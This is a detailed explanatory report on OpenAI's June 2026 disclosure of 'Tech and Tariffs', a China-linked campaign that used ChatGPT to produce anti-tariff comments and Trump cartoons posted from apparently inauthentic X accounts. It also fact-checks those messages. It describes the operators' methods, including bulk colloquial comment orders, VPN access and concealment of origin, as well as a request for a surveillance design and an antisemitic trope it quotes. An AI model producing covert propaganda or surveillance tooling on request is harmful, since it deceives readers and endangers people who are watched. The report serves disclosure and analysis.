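# The China-linked "Tech and Tariffs" ChatGPT campaign against US tariff and technology policy

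## What was the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, and what was happening when it ran?

"Tech and Tariffs" is the name that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave to a group of ChatGPT accounts probably run from China. Their users made short comments and political cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI disclosed the campaign on 10 June 2026 in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a threat report on two groups of accounts it had banned. Users in the other group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed AI data centers for higher US electricity bills. The tariff material was posted by accounts on X, which OpenAI connected to other X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

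Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) gives a single date range for both groups, late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI placed the start of the false data-theft posts in late 2025 but gave no first or last date for the comments and cartoons, so the Reuters range is the best available.

OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts in the group, the dates it banned them, the full text of any prompt (the instructions a user types into ChatGPT) or a list of the X accounts involved. It published screenshots of some posts, which show the kind of content the operators made but not how much they made or how the amount changed over the winter.

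OpenAI's June report appears to have been published on 10 June, the date on its announcement. The separate web page about this campaign, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), and the companion page, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), are both dated 1 June, but each carries a note that the text first appeared in the June report. A case study from the company's October 2025 report, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), is dated 1 October, so OpenAI seems to date such pages to the first of the month.

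### Terms

OpenAI described the campaign as an apparent covert influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. An American who posts an anti-tariff cartoon under their own name is taking part in that debate openly. If someone in China posts the same cartoon from an account made to look like an ordinary bystander's, the disguise makes the post covert, even if every word in the cartoon is true.

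A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators group because of shared behaviour or technical traces. The number of accounts in a cluster is not the number of people behind it, because one person can hold several accounts and several people can share one. Investigators can also include accounts that don't belong in the cluster or leave out ones that do.

An inauthentic account is a social media account that misrepresents who runs it or why. OpenAI usually described the accounts on X as "likely inauthentic." The hedge was reasonable because OpenAI can read what its users type into ChatGPT but does not run X, so it had to judge those accounts from outside, by what they posted and whom they reposted.

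"PRC-origin" means that investigators judge an operation to be run from the People's Republic of China. It does not necessarily mean that the Chinese government ordered or paid for the work, and OpenAI could not establish which institution this campaign's operators belonged to.

The operators reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so that the user appears to be where the server is. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, so anyone there who wants to use ChatGPT needs a VPN or a similar workaround, even for harmless purposes. Using a VPN is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. It also hides the user's location from investigators, which is one reason OpenAI wrote that the accounts "likely" originated in China.

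### The trade conflict up to October 2025

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. The current round of US tariffs on China began in 2018, and technology was part of the official case for them from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that year that China forced foreign firms to hand over technology and stole trade secrets by hacking. The USTR imposed tariffs of 7.5 to 25 percent on about $370 billion of imports under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government act against trade practices it considers unfair. China responded with tariffs on $110 billion of trade. The Biden administration kept most of the US tariffs and in 2024 added tariffs of 25 to 100 percent on electric vehicles, semiconductors, solar cells and some other goods.

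After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the rates climbed much faster. In February, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose a tariff over the fentanyl trade, and in April he used it to impose a 34 percent tariff over the trade deficit. China matched the April tariff, and within days each country was charging an extra 125 percent on many of the other's goods. Beijing also restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In May the two governments cut the 125 percent duties to 10 percent for 90 days, and in August they renewed the cut. The table gives the Congressional Research Service's approximate averages, which don't account for exemptions.

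| Date | Average US tariff on Chinese goods | Average Chinese tariff on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 2023 | 19% | 21% |
| March 2025 | 39% | 21% |
| April 2025 | 73%, then 164% | 55%, then 146% |
| May 2025 | 49% | 31% |
| November 2025 | 39% | 31% |
| February 2026 | 34% | 31% |

The calm ended on 9 October 2025, when China announced broad new export controls on rare earths. Such controls require companies to get a government licence before exporting the metals or related products and know-how. China dominates the market, so it can disrupt foreign factories by withholding licences. Trump responded that month by announcing an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

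That tariff never took effect. It does not appear in the Congressional Research Service's list of US actions, and according to the service, the average US tariff rate fell from 49 to 39 percent that autumn.

### The plenum, the truce and the campaign's timing

While the threat still stood, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee held its Fourth Plenum, which ended on 23 October. The committee adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's economic goals for 2026 to 2030. According to OpenAI's summary, the recommendations raised AI to a strategic technology and industrial priority and called for faster AI innovation and a nationwide "AI+" initiative.

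OpenAI gave the plenum more weight than the tariff threat in explaining the campaign. It reasoned that the party had a motive to damage a leading American AI company because it had just made AI a national priority. That motive is plausible, but a five-year plan names many priorities, and the order of two events cannot show that one prompted the other.

A week after the plenum closed, on 30 October, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the American version of the terms:

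- China would suspend the rare-earth controls of 9 October, issue general licences for rare earths and several other critical minerals, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of US soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.
- The United States would take 10 percentage points off the fentanyl tariff from 10 November 2025, and would hold the tariff from the April dispute at 10 percent until 10 November 2026.
- Washington would also suspend for a year a technology rule that extended its export restrictions from blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

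The White House also said that China would suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025. But China kept a 10 percent additional duty on US goods and still had it a year later.

These dates don't fit OpenAI's description well. The company wrote that the campaign occurred "amid a sharp escalation" between the two countries, at the time of the 100 percent announcement, and also that it followed the plenum. The meeting in Busan took place only seven days after the plenum ended. If the campaign followed the plenum and ran into early 2026, as Reuters reported, then nearly all of it took place during the truce, while Washington was lowering its tariffs on China. It is also unclear which activity OpenAI was dating. The remark comes straight after a discussion of attempts to harm OpenAI's reputation, so "the campaign" may refer only to the false stories about stolen ChatGPT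 data, and the anti-tariff cartoons may have started earlier.

Tariff and technology disputes continued after the truce, so the campaign would still have had material for its cartoons. In December 2025 the USTR ruled that Chinese policies on older types of computer chip were grounds for tariffs, but it set the rate at zero until June 2027. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips from all countries but exempted most imports. On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the president cannot use IEEPA to impose tariffs. The ruling struck down the fentanyl tariff and the April 2025 tariff, the two duties at the centre of the Busan deal. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff on goods from every country, which the law allowed to run for 150 days. It is not known whether the operators were still posting by then.

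### From the court ruling to December 2026

The administration began rebuilding the tariffs on a stronger legal basis. In March 2026 the USTR opened two sets of Section 301 investigations, one into trading partners' failure to ban goods made with forced labour and one into excess manufacturing capacity. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China Briefing, a publication for foreign companies in China, reported that Beijing appeared willing to accept replacement tariffs as long as they did not exceed the level agreed in Busan. On 2 June the USTR proposed a forced-labour tariff of 12.5 percent on Chinese goods. OpenAI published its report eight days later, while the tariffs were still under debate but months after the activity it described.

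The 12.5 percent tariff took effect on 24 July, as the temporary global tariff expired. According to the law firm Wiley's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026), the new duties were 10 to 12.5 percent for economies that together supply more than 99 percent of US imports. The net increase for China was 2.5 percentage points.

Both governments have extended the truce for short periods at a time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. Bessent said the two sides wanted to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China followed on 9 November. It will keep suspending a 24 percent additional tariff on US goods while retaining the 10 percent one, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China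 extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026). Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) adds that export-control waivers for certain critical minerals will also last until 10 January 2027, and that a $60 billion package of mutual tariff cuts, proposed by the two sides after the Washington summit, was still unfinished. Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times, in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, that Washington had extended its own suspensions, including the one on the export rule for affiliates.

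On 25 November, USTR (2026) announced that its investigations into excess capacity had found against 14 economies, including China. The draft rate for most Chinese goods is up to 20 percent, but the existing 12.5 percent duty counts towards it, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), so the increase would be at most 7.5 points. That would bring the replacement tariffs to the ceiling that Beijing says Washington promised to respect, which Chen (2026) puts at 20 percent in *US so-called ‘overcapacity’ tariffs can’t fix productivity woes*, also in the Global Times. The older duties from 2018 onwards are added on top, so VOA's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) gives totals above 40 percent for certain products.

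The US tariff rate on Chinese goods in late 2026 depends on how it is measured. Legis1, a news site about Congress, reported an average of about 36.5 percent as of July, citing the Congressional Research Service's August update. USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate* divides the duties collected by the value of the goods, which gives 22.8 percent for August 2026, compared with 30.6 percent for 2025 as a whole. The collected rate is lower largely because of exemptions and because buyers tend to shift away from the goods with the highest duties. By either measure, US tariffs on Chinese goods are far higher than before 2018 and much lower than at their peak in April 2025.

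None of the November proposals is in force. The USTR will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and open its hearings on 25 January, fifteen days after the truce is due to expire.

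## What did the accounts make, for whom, and where was it posted?

OpenAI found that the group mostly used ChatGPT to produce short English comments and political cartoons, which accounts on X then posted. The same users also requested Chinese comments and articles on subjects unrelated to trade, asked for material in Italian and Japanese, and used ChatGPT for some office work. For most of this other work, OpenAI described what the users requested but not where the results went.

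### From prompt to post

The users wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, even when they wanted text in another language. They often asked for a specific number of comments at once, written in a colloquial tone and within a short character limit. One of them told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit the PRC or advance pro-PRC narratives.

Ordering differently worded comments in bulk lets an operator give each account its own line instead of pasting the same text everywhere, which readers and platforms would notice. The colloquial tone helps avoid the poor English of earlier operations. In an online talk on 25 June, OpenAI (2026) investigators described Russian and Chinese operations as "legendary for how bad they've been at English". One recalled a Chinese operation from around 2018 whose YouTube accounts posed as Americans. As the investigator remembered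 it, one video title had the "water of American democracy" failing to hold up "the boat of presidential rule". Language models rarely make that kind of mistake. But OpenAI mentioned the bulk orders while discussing the group's Chinese comments, so the users may have ordered the English ones differently.

OpenAI did not describe how the text and images got from ChatGPT to X. Its investigators said in the talk that some operations seem to have a dozen people working in one room, each with a ChatGPT account, while others use a single ChatGPT account to supply many social media accounts. Either arrangement would fit what OpenAI published about this group.

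The link between the ChatGPT accounts and the posts on X is still the firmest evidence about content, because OpenAI can compare what its models wrote with what appeared in public. In a Russian operation, for example, the investigators said they found all six tweets from one request on X within about half a day. For "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI published screenshots of X posts and said the operation had generated both their text and their images.

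Little is known about the X accounts. OpenAI looked closely at one set, which included accounts from this campaign and accounts that spread the false data-theft story. All were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers and only a few posts. X appears to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

The operators may have used other tools besides ChatGPT. The false data-theft posts do not seem to have come from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI thought the accounts behind them were probably part of the same network. OpenAI had also reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI would not see anything the operators wrote that way.

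### The cartoons

News reports describe two of the cartoons. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), one shows Trump in American-flag trousers marked "America First", swinging a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" into a wall that reads "Global Future". In the other, Trump saws a ladder while standing on it. Business News Orange County's *OpenAI says a suspected China-linked influence operation tried to sway the debate* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article, describes this as an image of carelessness.

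The mallet cartoon shows the American drive for technological supremacy damaging a future that belongs to everyone, while the ladder cartoon shows Trump suffering, which suggests that the policy hurts the country that adopted it. Readers in any country could agree with the first cartoon. The second seems more likely to worry Americans, though foreign readers might simply enjoy it.

Without its labels, the mallet cartoon would show only a man hitting a wall. The labels make it quick to understand but not very subtle. *OpenAI*, an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, notes that some images from Chinese operations look clunky or push their message too directly, in a way that shows unfamiliarity with English and with what spreads online.

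The users specified that the cartoons should show only Trump, with no imagery of China or Xi Jinping. OpenAI did not explain why. The users may have wanted to conceal the cartoons' origin. Xi has used tariffs too, as CyberScoop points out, and a cartoon that leaves China out looks like a comment on American conduct rather than an argument from the other side of the dispute. They may also have wanted to avoid caricaturing Xi by accident, which is politically dangerous in China and would hardly suit an operator working for the Communist Party's benefit. Concealment is the better guess, because caution about Xi would not explain the ban on all imagery of China.

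It is less clear whether the rule covered the written comments. OpenAI applied it to the group's "content" in general in the introduction to its report, but mentioned only cartoons in the detailed account. The rule probably covered only the cartoons, because the comments were about competition between the United States and China, which would be hard to discuss without naming China.

The X account that posted one of the Trump cartoons also posted a cartoon with an image purporting to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. OpenAI did not attribute that cartoon to ChatGPT. Accounts from an earlier China-linked operation had already shared the Marcos material, so the person running the X account may have been reusing it.

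### The messages

OpenAI called US-China technological competition the campaign's "most distinctive theme". The operators wrote about it through six subjects:

- tariffs
- rare earths
- AI
- 5G mobile networks
- new energy, a Chinese policy term that covers solar power, wind power and electric vehicles
- industrial resilience, meaning a country's ability to keep its factories running when foreign supplies stop

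In all of them, the operators argued that the United States wants technological dominance and the power to make the rules for everyone else. They presented tariffs as a weapon in a contest over technology and treated the effects on trade or prices as secondary.

The apparent lack of interest in prices is odd for a campaign that supposedly wanted to stir up Americans. In a March 2026 Harris poll cited by Axios, seven in ten Americans said that Trump's tariffs had made them pay more, so prices would have been an easy grievance to exploit. Yet OpenAI's description of the comments and cartoons doesn't mention shop prices or household budgets. OpenAI concluded that both groups had tried to connect US technology policy to "everyday economic anxieties and geopolitical instability", but the details it published about "Tech and Tariffs" support only the part about geopolitics. The operators may have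 written comments about prices that OpenAI left out of its summary.

Other messages concerned US treatment of allies. The operators accused the United States of isolationism and of "hegemonism", a term in Chinese politics for a great power's domination of other countries. They also alleged that Washington was stabbing its allies in the back by valuing profit over loyalty. An ally could accuse Washington of both isolationism and hegemonism if it believed the United States still wanted to set the terms but no longer wanted the obligations.

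OpenAI also described a post, written with ChatGPT, about US intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks. The post has no direct connection to tariffs, but it fits the wider argument about technology because believing it would give readers a reason to distrust American involvement in telecommunications. OpenAI did not say how many posts covered each subject, and "most distinctive" does not necessarily mean most common.

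### The Chinese-language output

According to OpenAI, the group's users also generated large batches of short comments in Chinese, as well as articles, on "a range of other topics" besides tariffs and technology. This material favoured the PRC, attacked the United States and Israel, and harassed Chinese dissidents. Some of it repeated antisemitic tropes, including the claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion", a version of the old conspiracy theory that Jews secretly control the press through money.

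Most news coverage left out the campaign's antisemitic content. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* mentions it, but describes "antisemitic memes" about Jewish capital dictating American policy. OpenAI described comments and articles, and the trope it quoted was about public opinion, not policy.

OpenAI wrote that the users "generated" this material, which suggests that ChatGPT produced at least some of it. The company reported no refusals for this group, but said its models did refuse to write inflammatory or personal attacks when users in the data-center group asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". OpenAI did not name the dissidents whom the "Tech and Tariffs" users harassed, or say whether any of them saw the comments.

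Sources differ on where the Chinese comments were meant to go. Reuters reported that the group wanted them for the comment sections of Chinese-language articles, and a later version of the story, *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), kept that detail. OpenAI's phrase was "short comments in Chinese language and articles", which most naturally means that the users generated both comments and articles. Reuters may have learned more at OpenAI's press briefing, or its reporter may have read the phrase differently. Neither company named a website.

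OpenAI does not seem to have found any comments by the operators under news articles. It classified the campaign as activity on a single platform, X. PC Gamer also mentions Facebook, but it was describing both groups together, and the Facebook activity in OpenAI's report belongs to the data-center campaign.

### Languages and audiences

The table shows which readers each language could reach and where the material is known to have appeared. OpenAI named an audience only for Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The Italian and Japanese audiences are inferred from the language.

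| Language | Material | Likely readers | Known place of posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Comments on technology, tariffs and US conduct | International, including Americans | X |
| Italian | Content critical of the United States | People in Italy | None reported |
| Japanese | Content critical of the United States | People in Japan | None reported |
| Traditional Chinese | Content critical of the United States | People in Taiwan | None reported |
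| Chinese (script not given) | Comments and articles on other topics, including attacks on Israel and dissidents | Not stated | None confirmed; intended for article comment sections, according to Reuters |

OpenAI concluded that the operation "had a global remit and sought to influence international audiences", but this is hard to see from how the company presented its findings. The report's title refers to "AI debates in the US", and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the operators had tried to insert themselves into "an ongoing American debate". In the talk two weeks later, OpenAI investigators described both groups as trying to interfere in US debates.

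Journalists followed the title. Fox 29's headline, *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (2026), names only Americans as the target of both campaigns, although the article mentions that the data-center group also targeted overseas Chinese. Axios described the campaigns as "targeting U.S. debates over tariffs and AI data centers", which is closer to the evidence because a debate about US policy can have foreign readers.

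The English posts were not necessarily meant for Americans. People all over the world read English on X, and Chinese operations have used it for audiences or subjects outside the United States. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a network that mostly wrote English posts about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea. English is also an official language of the Philippines, where the Marcos cartoon would have meant far more than in the United States.

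The campaign's possible aims depended on its audience. Americans can press their own government to drop a tariff, while readers in Italy, Japan or Taiwan can lose confidence in the United States. That loss of confidence could also help Beijing, because the United States relies on its partners' cooperation in trying to keep Chinese equipment out of 5G networks and advanced chip technology out of China. Italy and Japan are treaty allies, and Taiwan depends on American weapons and political support, so a message about betrayed allies makes much more sense for readers there than for Americans worried about prices.

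Americans may still have been a target. Most of the group's work consisted of English comments and cartoons, and the subject was a US president during a domestic argument over trade. OpenAI also reported requests for the other languages but showed no posts in them, so the attempt to reach Italy, Japan and Taiwan may have been small or may never have gone beyond ChatGPT. The evidence fits a campaign against US policy aimed at readers in several countries, probably including the United States, rather than at Americans alone.

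### Did the accounts pose as Americans?

Some coverage gives the impression that both groups pretended to be American. CyberScoop wrote that both did so on platforms such as X and YouTube. Tom's Hardware introduced the two groups together, then wrote that the accounts' operators "posed on X as Americans from a range of backgrounds".

OpenAI made that claim only about the data-center group, whose users took on the roles of students, mothers, clerks and other people living in the United States. It called the X accounts in "Tech and Tariffs" likely inauthentic but did not describe the identities they used. A Chinese operator can run such an account under an invented Italian identity, or under a name and picture that suggest no nationality.

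The confusion may have come from the press briefing, where Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, described a foreign operation "using fake accounts, posing as Americans". CyberScoop quoted the remark in an article about both campaigns, while Business News Orange County quoted it in a passage about data centers. Some of the tariff accounts may well have claimed to be American, but OpenAI has not published evidence that they did.

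### Office work and the monitoring system

The users also had ChatGPT edit work reports, but OpenAI did not describe their contents. The reports it did describe, on how to build believable accounts and avoid detection on Facebook, came from the data-center group, although CyberScoop attributes them only to "the actors". Work reports suggest that the users answered to a supervisor or a client. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes an earlier case in which accounts generating social media posts in bulk also drafted internal performance reviews.

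Other requests concerned public opinion inside China. The users asked for assessments of the risk that events such as protests or school-bullying incidents posed to public opinion. They also asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for an AI system that would watch what people said online. As OpenAI described the request, the system would:

1. automatically collect what the users called "harmful" information from the social media accounts of "key persons";
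2. store logs;
3. download videos automatically and analyse their meaning on a large scale;
4. send notifications about risks.

ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data that would apply to almost any large database. It did not suggest how to collect the data, the step that would have made the system a surveillance tool.

OpenAI did not call this a refusal, though it used that word when its models would not insult Li Ying. ChatGPT may have deliberately avoided the subject of data collection, or it may have given a vague answer to a broad question. The users asked for a proposal, not working software, and it is unknown whether they asked again, took the idea to another model or had the means to build the system.

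Others in China had made similar requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reported that the company had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, that had used ChatGPT to help plan surveillance and profile individuals. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI recalled one such request for help drafting a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people the authorities had categorised as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

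## How do its messages compare with the facts and with Beijing's public line?

Most of the campaign's messages were opinions, including a cartoon of Trump breaking down a wall marked "Global Future" and a complaint that America values profit over loyalty. But some included claims that can be checked against public records: that Washington wants technological dominance and the power to make the rules, that its tariffs serve that aim, and that its intelligence agencies hacked mobile networks.

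The line about "Jewish capital" manipulating public opinion is a slur. It blames Jews as a group and names no owner, newspaper or decision that anyone could investigate.

Most of the comments are public only in OpenAI's summary. A summary can make a crude post look more reasonable than it was, so the verdicts below apply to the arguments as OpenAI described them.

### Does the United States seek technological dominance?

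The US government says it is seeking global dominance in artificial intelligence. The first sentence of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On 11 December, when the campaign was probably running, he signed an executive order to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was aimed mainly at AI laws passed by individual US states.

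The claim about rule-making also has support. The Action Plan calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards abroad and for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) lists among the administration's vital interests that American technology and standards should "drive the world forward". The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August after the campaign, is more explicit. In it, the administration promises to work with like-minded partners to shape the norms, standards and governance of critical technologies in ways that help US competitiveness.

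The operators went beyond these documents when they added the charge of hegemonism. In the 2025 strategy, the administration rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States, and a country can want to lead in a technology without wanting to rule others. A reader may doubt the administration's sincerity, especially since it demands American preeminence in the Western Hemisphere in the same strategy, but the documents aren't enough to establish its motives.

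China also wants a say in the rules for AI. Three days after the Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai.

### Are the tariffs a means to that end?

Some US tariffs are meant to strengthen American industry and technology. The 2025 strategy includes "the strategic use of tariffs" in a plan to bring industry back to the United States, with a focus on critical and emerging technologies. USTR has also described tariffs as one tool of a trade policy that enhances the country's "industrial and technological advantages". The January 2026 tariff on advanced chips fits the operators' argument particularly well. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it exempts chips for US data centers, research and start-ups, and the commerce secretary can add exemptions that advance American technological capacity.

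But the largest tariffs of 2025 had other stated purposes. According to a Reuters story in FBC News, *Trump imposes new global tariffs, drawing protests* (2026), Trump justified one by citing the fentanyl trade and imposed the "reciprocal" duties of 10 to 50 percent to try to shrink the trade deficit. In March 2026, US trade representative Jamieson Greer sent Congress the administration's trade agenda. The announcement, USTR's *Ambassador Greer Announces 2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026), discussed jobs, market access and unfair foreign practices but did not mention technological dominance.

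The choice of goods also counts against the operators' claim that the tariffs were mainly meant to win a technology race. In April 2025 the administration exempted smartphones, computers and chips from the reciprocal tariffs, but it kept the tariffs on coffee and bananas until November. A government with that main aim would be unlikely to exempt technology products first. Technology competition was a real motive for the tariffs, but the operators overstated its importance.

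### Has Washington betrayed its allies?

The tariffs are on record, though nobody can measure whether they are a betrayal. The operators used the languages of Japan, Taiwan and Italy, and the United States taxes goods from all three. Italian goods face the European Union's rate. The table gives the general tariffs, but cars, steel and some other goods have separate rates.

| Economy | Late 2025 | From 24 July 2026 | Proposed in November 2026 |
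|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15% | 12.5% | 15% |
| European Union | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Taiwan | 20% | 10% | 15% |

The 15 percent rates include ordinary customs duties. Taiwan's 20 percent rate was added to those duties until a January 2026 deal lowered it to 15 percent. The July figures are from *美因強迫勞動對日加徵12.5%關稅 日本表遺憾* (2026), by Taiwan's Central News Agency, and the November figures are from *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

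Allied leaders were unhappy with the 2025 tariff rates, but most defended the deals they had made. Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, presented 15 percent as the lowest rate for any country with a trade surplus with the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said 15 percent was the best the EU could get. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, called the island's 20 percent rate temporary. The French prime minister, François Bayrou, came closest to the campaign's tone when he described the EU's deal as submission.

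The forced-labour tariffs of 2026 drew angrier replies, but too late to have inspired the campaign. A senior EU lawmaker called the American finding "utterly absurd", according to Daily Sabah's *US floats new tariffs over forced labor claims, irking EU, China*. Kurtenbach and Chan (2026) reported in *New U.S. tariffs linked to claims of foreign forced labor* that Australia's trade minister called the tariffs "completely unjustified". Japan rejected the accusation but expressed only "regret" and wanted to keep its existing deal, according to Chew (2026) in *US tariffs dispute over forced labour claims*.

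The 2025 strategy gives some support to the operators' messages. The administration complained of "free-riding" by other countries and said that it might offer better terms on trade, technology and weapons to those that take on more of their own defence and match American export controls. An ally could fairly say that this makes better terms conditional on loyalty.

However, Washington still treats these allies better than it treats China. Under the November proposal, their goods would face tariffs of at most 15 percent, while most Chinese goods would face 20 percent on top of the older duties, or 40 percent if the truce collapsed. The proposal also restores the rates Japan and the EU faced before the Supreme Court's ruling, the Jiji news agency reported in *(Update 2) U.S. to Impose Tariffs on Japan, Others for Overproduction* (2026). The administration could have used the new investigations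 to set higher rates, but it kept to the limits it had negotiated.

The charge of isolationism is weaker. The administration professes a "predisposition to non-interventionism", but in the same strategy document it promises to deter war in Asia and reassert the Monroe Doctrine, the old US policy of keeping outside powers out of the Western Hemisphere.

### What did the operators leave out?

As far as OpenAI's account shows, the campaign's largest omission was China's own conduct. A reader who saw only the image of Trump with a mallet would not learn that China was charging tariffs too. Even after the truce, China's tariffs on American goods averaged roughly 31 percent, about four times their 2017 level. Much of that was retaliation, so a fair critic could still blame Washington for starting the round.

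The operators also wrote about rare earths. Rules that China announced on 9 October would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The operators had accused Washington of wanting this kind of rule-making power. China suspended those rules after the Busan meeting but kept an earlier set, from April 2025, which covers seven rare earths. OpenAI did not say how the comments dealt with China's controls, and some may have defended them.

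The Japanese-language material has a similar gap. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China then discouraged travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood, and in January it banned exports of goods with military uses meant for Japan's armed forces. The operators may have been writing in Japanese about a disloyal America that winter, but the more immediate economic pressure on Japan was coming from Beijing.

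### The post about hacked mobile networks

On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, made a related accusation. It said the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked the centre that keeps China's standard time, beginning in 2022 by getting into staff members' phones through a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service. This accusation concerned phones and computers at one institution, not mobile networks. The China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a trade body, had come closer to the campaign's claim in March 2025, when it alleged that US agencies spied through SIM cards, handsets and phone companies' networks.

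OpenAI did not date the post or connect it to either accusation. The post's writer may have been repeating official material or drawing on much older reports. In 2014 the news site The Intercept published leaked documents about AURORAGOLD, an NSA programme that collected technical information on the world's mobile operators and looked for weaknesses in their networks. There is therefore good evidence that American agencies target mobile networks, whether or not the post's specific allegation is true.

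Washington makes the same complaint about Beijing. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into several large American phone companies. China denies involvement.

### How close was the campaign to Beijing's public line?

The campaign's main argument had appeared several years earlier in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), in which China's Foreign Ministry devoted a chapter to "technological hegemony". As one example, the chapter says Washington used a Section 301 investigation and retaliatory tariffs in the 1980s to break Japan's semiconductor industry. This example presents tariffs as a weapon in a technology contest and a betrayed ally as the victim, which is most of what the operators wrote.

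Chinese officials used similar language in the autumn of 2025. After Trump announced the 100 percent tariff, the Commerce Ministry said China did not want a tariff war but was not afraid of one, and it accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Chinese state media continued the theme of allies after the campaign. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted an expert who warned that large-scale Section 301 investigations could erode trade cooperation between the United States and its allies.

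Unlike the operators, whose cartoons left China out, the Commerce Ministry was speaking for China and had to defend the country's own controls. Its official statements pointed out that the American control list covered more than 3,000 items and the Chinese list about 900.

The campaign's treatment of Trump also differed from Beijing's diplomacy, at least after the truce. In Busan, Xi told Trump that China's development went hand in hand with making America great again. Cartoons of Trump smashing walls and sawing through his own ladder are hard to reconcile with that message, though some may predate the meeting.

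The antisemitic comments are further from official language. Chinese diplomats criticise Israel's government but do not publicly blame Jewish capital. State media have been less careful. In October 2023 the broadcaster CCTV promoted a discussion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about the claim that Jews control most American wealth.

### Why call arguable opinions deceptive?

Chinese state media had already published AI satire of the tariffs under their own names. In April 2025 CGTN released a song it labelled as AI-generated, "Look What You Taxed Us Through", about Americans struggling with higher prices. Xinhua's English-language video channel followed with "T.A.R.I.F.F.", a short AI-made film in which a robot built to impose tariffs destroys itself. Both are propaganda, and the song appeals more directly to American shoppers than anything OpenAI described from the covert campaign.

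The accounts on X withheld that information. A person who reads a complaint about American tariffs from a Chinese broadcaster knows that the broadcaster has a stake in the dispute and will probably leave out China's side of it. The reader trusts the same complaint more when it comes from an apparent bystander, and has less reason to look for what is missing. Running several accounts from one office adds a second deception, because they look like separate people who reached the same conclusion independently, and readers often take the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it.

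Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator, made a similar distinction about the two campaigns. According to CyberScoop, he told reporters that the views in these debates were "reasonable" and "sincerely held", but objected to a covert foreign operation posing as Americans to shape them. OpenAI has not shown that the tariff accounts posed as Americans, but hiding a Chinese operator behind any other identity would mislead readers in the same way.

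Exposing the accounts therefore does not refute their arguments. The United States does seek dominance in AI, and someone who read that in one of these posts learned something true from a dishonest source. An American or Italian who opposes the tariffs for the reasons given in the posts is not spreading Chinese propaganda.

### What can the match reveal about who gave the orders?

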